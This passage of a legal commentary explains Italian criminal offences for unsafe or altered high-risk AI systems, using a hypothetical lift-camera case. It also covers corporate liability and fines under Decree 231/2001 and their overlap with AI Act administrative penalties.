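| Failing to adopt the required security or human oversight measures | 1 to 5 years in prison | 2 to 8 years |
| Altering a high-risk system | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

The offence does not require an injury. If the Bergamo lift firm knowingly skipped the required low-light tests of its camera, and the doors then began to close on people, its managers could face up to five years in prison even if every passenger escaped unhurt. If a passenger died, prosecutors could also use the existing manslaughter law.

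The second offence covers tampering. A hacker who disabled the camera would commit it, and so could a maintenance technician who deliberately lowered the system's sensitivity to make the doors close faster. The draft punished altering a system only where no more serious crime applied.

The government changed the article between June and September. The draft set the higher penalties for danger to public safety or State security, and the final version keeps them only for State security. The draft also covered anyone who neglected security measures when using a system professionally. Under the published text, professional users are punishable only if they intentionally omit human oversight. A hospital manager who carelessly left a diagnostic system without a trained supervisor would therefore not be liable for this offence, but a developer who was grossly negligent in designing the system would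 be. Gross negligence reduces the sentence by a sixth to a third.

The change makes sense because deployers often can't judge a system's technical security. But it leaves a gap, since many accidents happen when an organisation gradually stops supervising a system that usually works, without anyone deciding to.

The bigger difficulty is legal certainty. The Italian Constitution requires criminal laws to be precise, and this offence punishes failure to take "prescribed" measures that are "suitable" to prevent malfunctions. For high-risk AI, most of the prescribed measures come from the AI Act and don't yet apply, and the technical standards that will explain them are late. A prosecutor would struggle to convict a developer in 2026 of omitting a measure that becomes compulsory in December 2027. Supporters of the offence could reply, more convincingly once the standards exist, that workplace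 safety law also refers to outside technical rules and that the requirement of real danger keeps trivial breaches out of the criminal courts.

### When the company is liable too

Under Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, an Italian company can be liable for certain crimes that its managers or staff commit in its interest or for its benefit. Decree 160/2026 adds the offences in Articles 437-bis and 612-quater to those crimes. Article 612-quater, which Law 132/2025 created, covers unlawfully spreading AI-generated or altered content.

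Courts calculate these fines in units called quotas, each worth between €258 and €1,549.

| Crime | Quotas | Range in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Article 437-bis, unsafe or altered high-risk systems | 600 to 1,000 | €154,800 to €1,549,000 |
| Article 612-quater, harmful deepfakes | 200 to 700 | €51,600 to €1,084,300 |

A court can also suspend or revoke licences connected with the crime, exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies, or ban it from advertising. As Rijo notes, these bans last between three months and two years, and the decree doesn't allow the court to stop the company's business altogether. A year without advertising might hurt a fictional cosmetics firm that promoted a cream with a fake video of a well-known doctor more than the fine would. Exclusion from public contracts would stop the Bergamo firm from supplying lifts to hospitals and stations.

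A company can avoid liability if, before the crime, it had adopted and effectively applied a suitable compliance programme supervised by an independent body. If a senior manager committed the crime, the company must also prove that the manager fraudulently evaded the programme. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* therefore treats the new offences as a reason for companies to extend their risk assessments to AI. In Bergamo, that could mean recording who tested the camera, who may change its settings and who can stop a lift from leaving the factory.

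In the draft of Decree 179, administrative fines apply unless the act is a crime, and the maximum for a large provider is €15 million or 3% of turnover. If a court applied that exception to the company as well as the guilty manager, a provider whose failings put lives at risk would face a fine of at most about €1.5 million, a tenth of what it could pay for a failing that endangered nobody. The company would still risk the bans and the confiscation of its profit from the crime. ACN could argue that the exception covers only the person who committed the crime, but then the company might pay twice for the same failing, and its lawyers would invoke the EU rule against double punishment.
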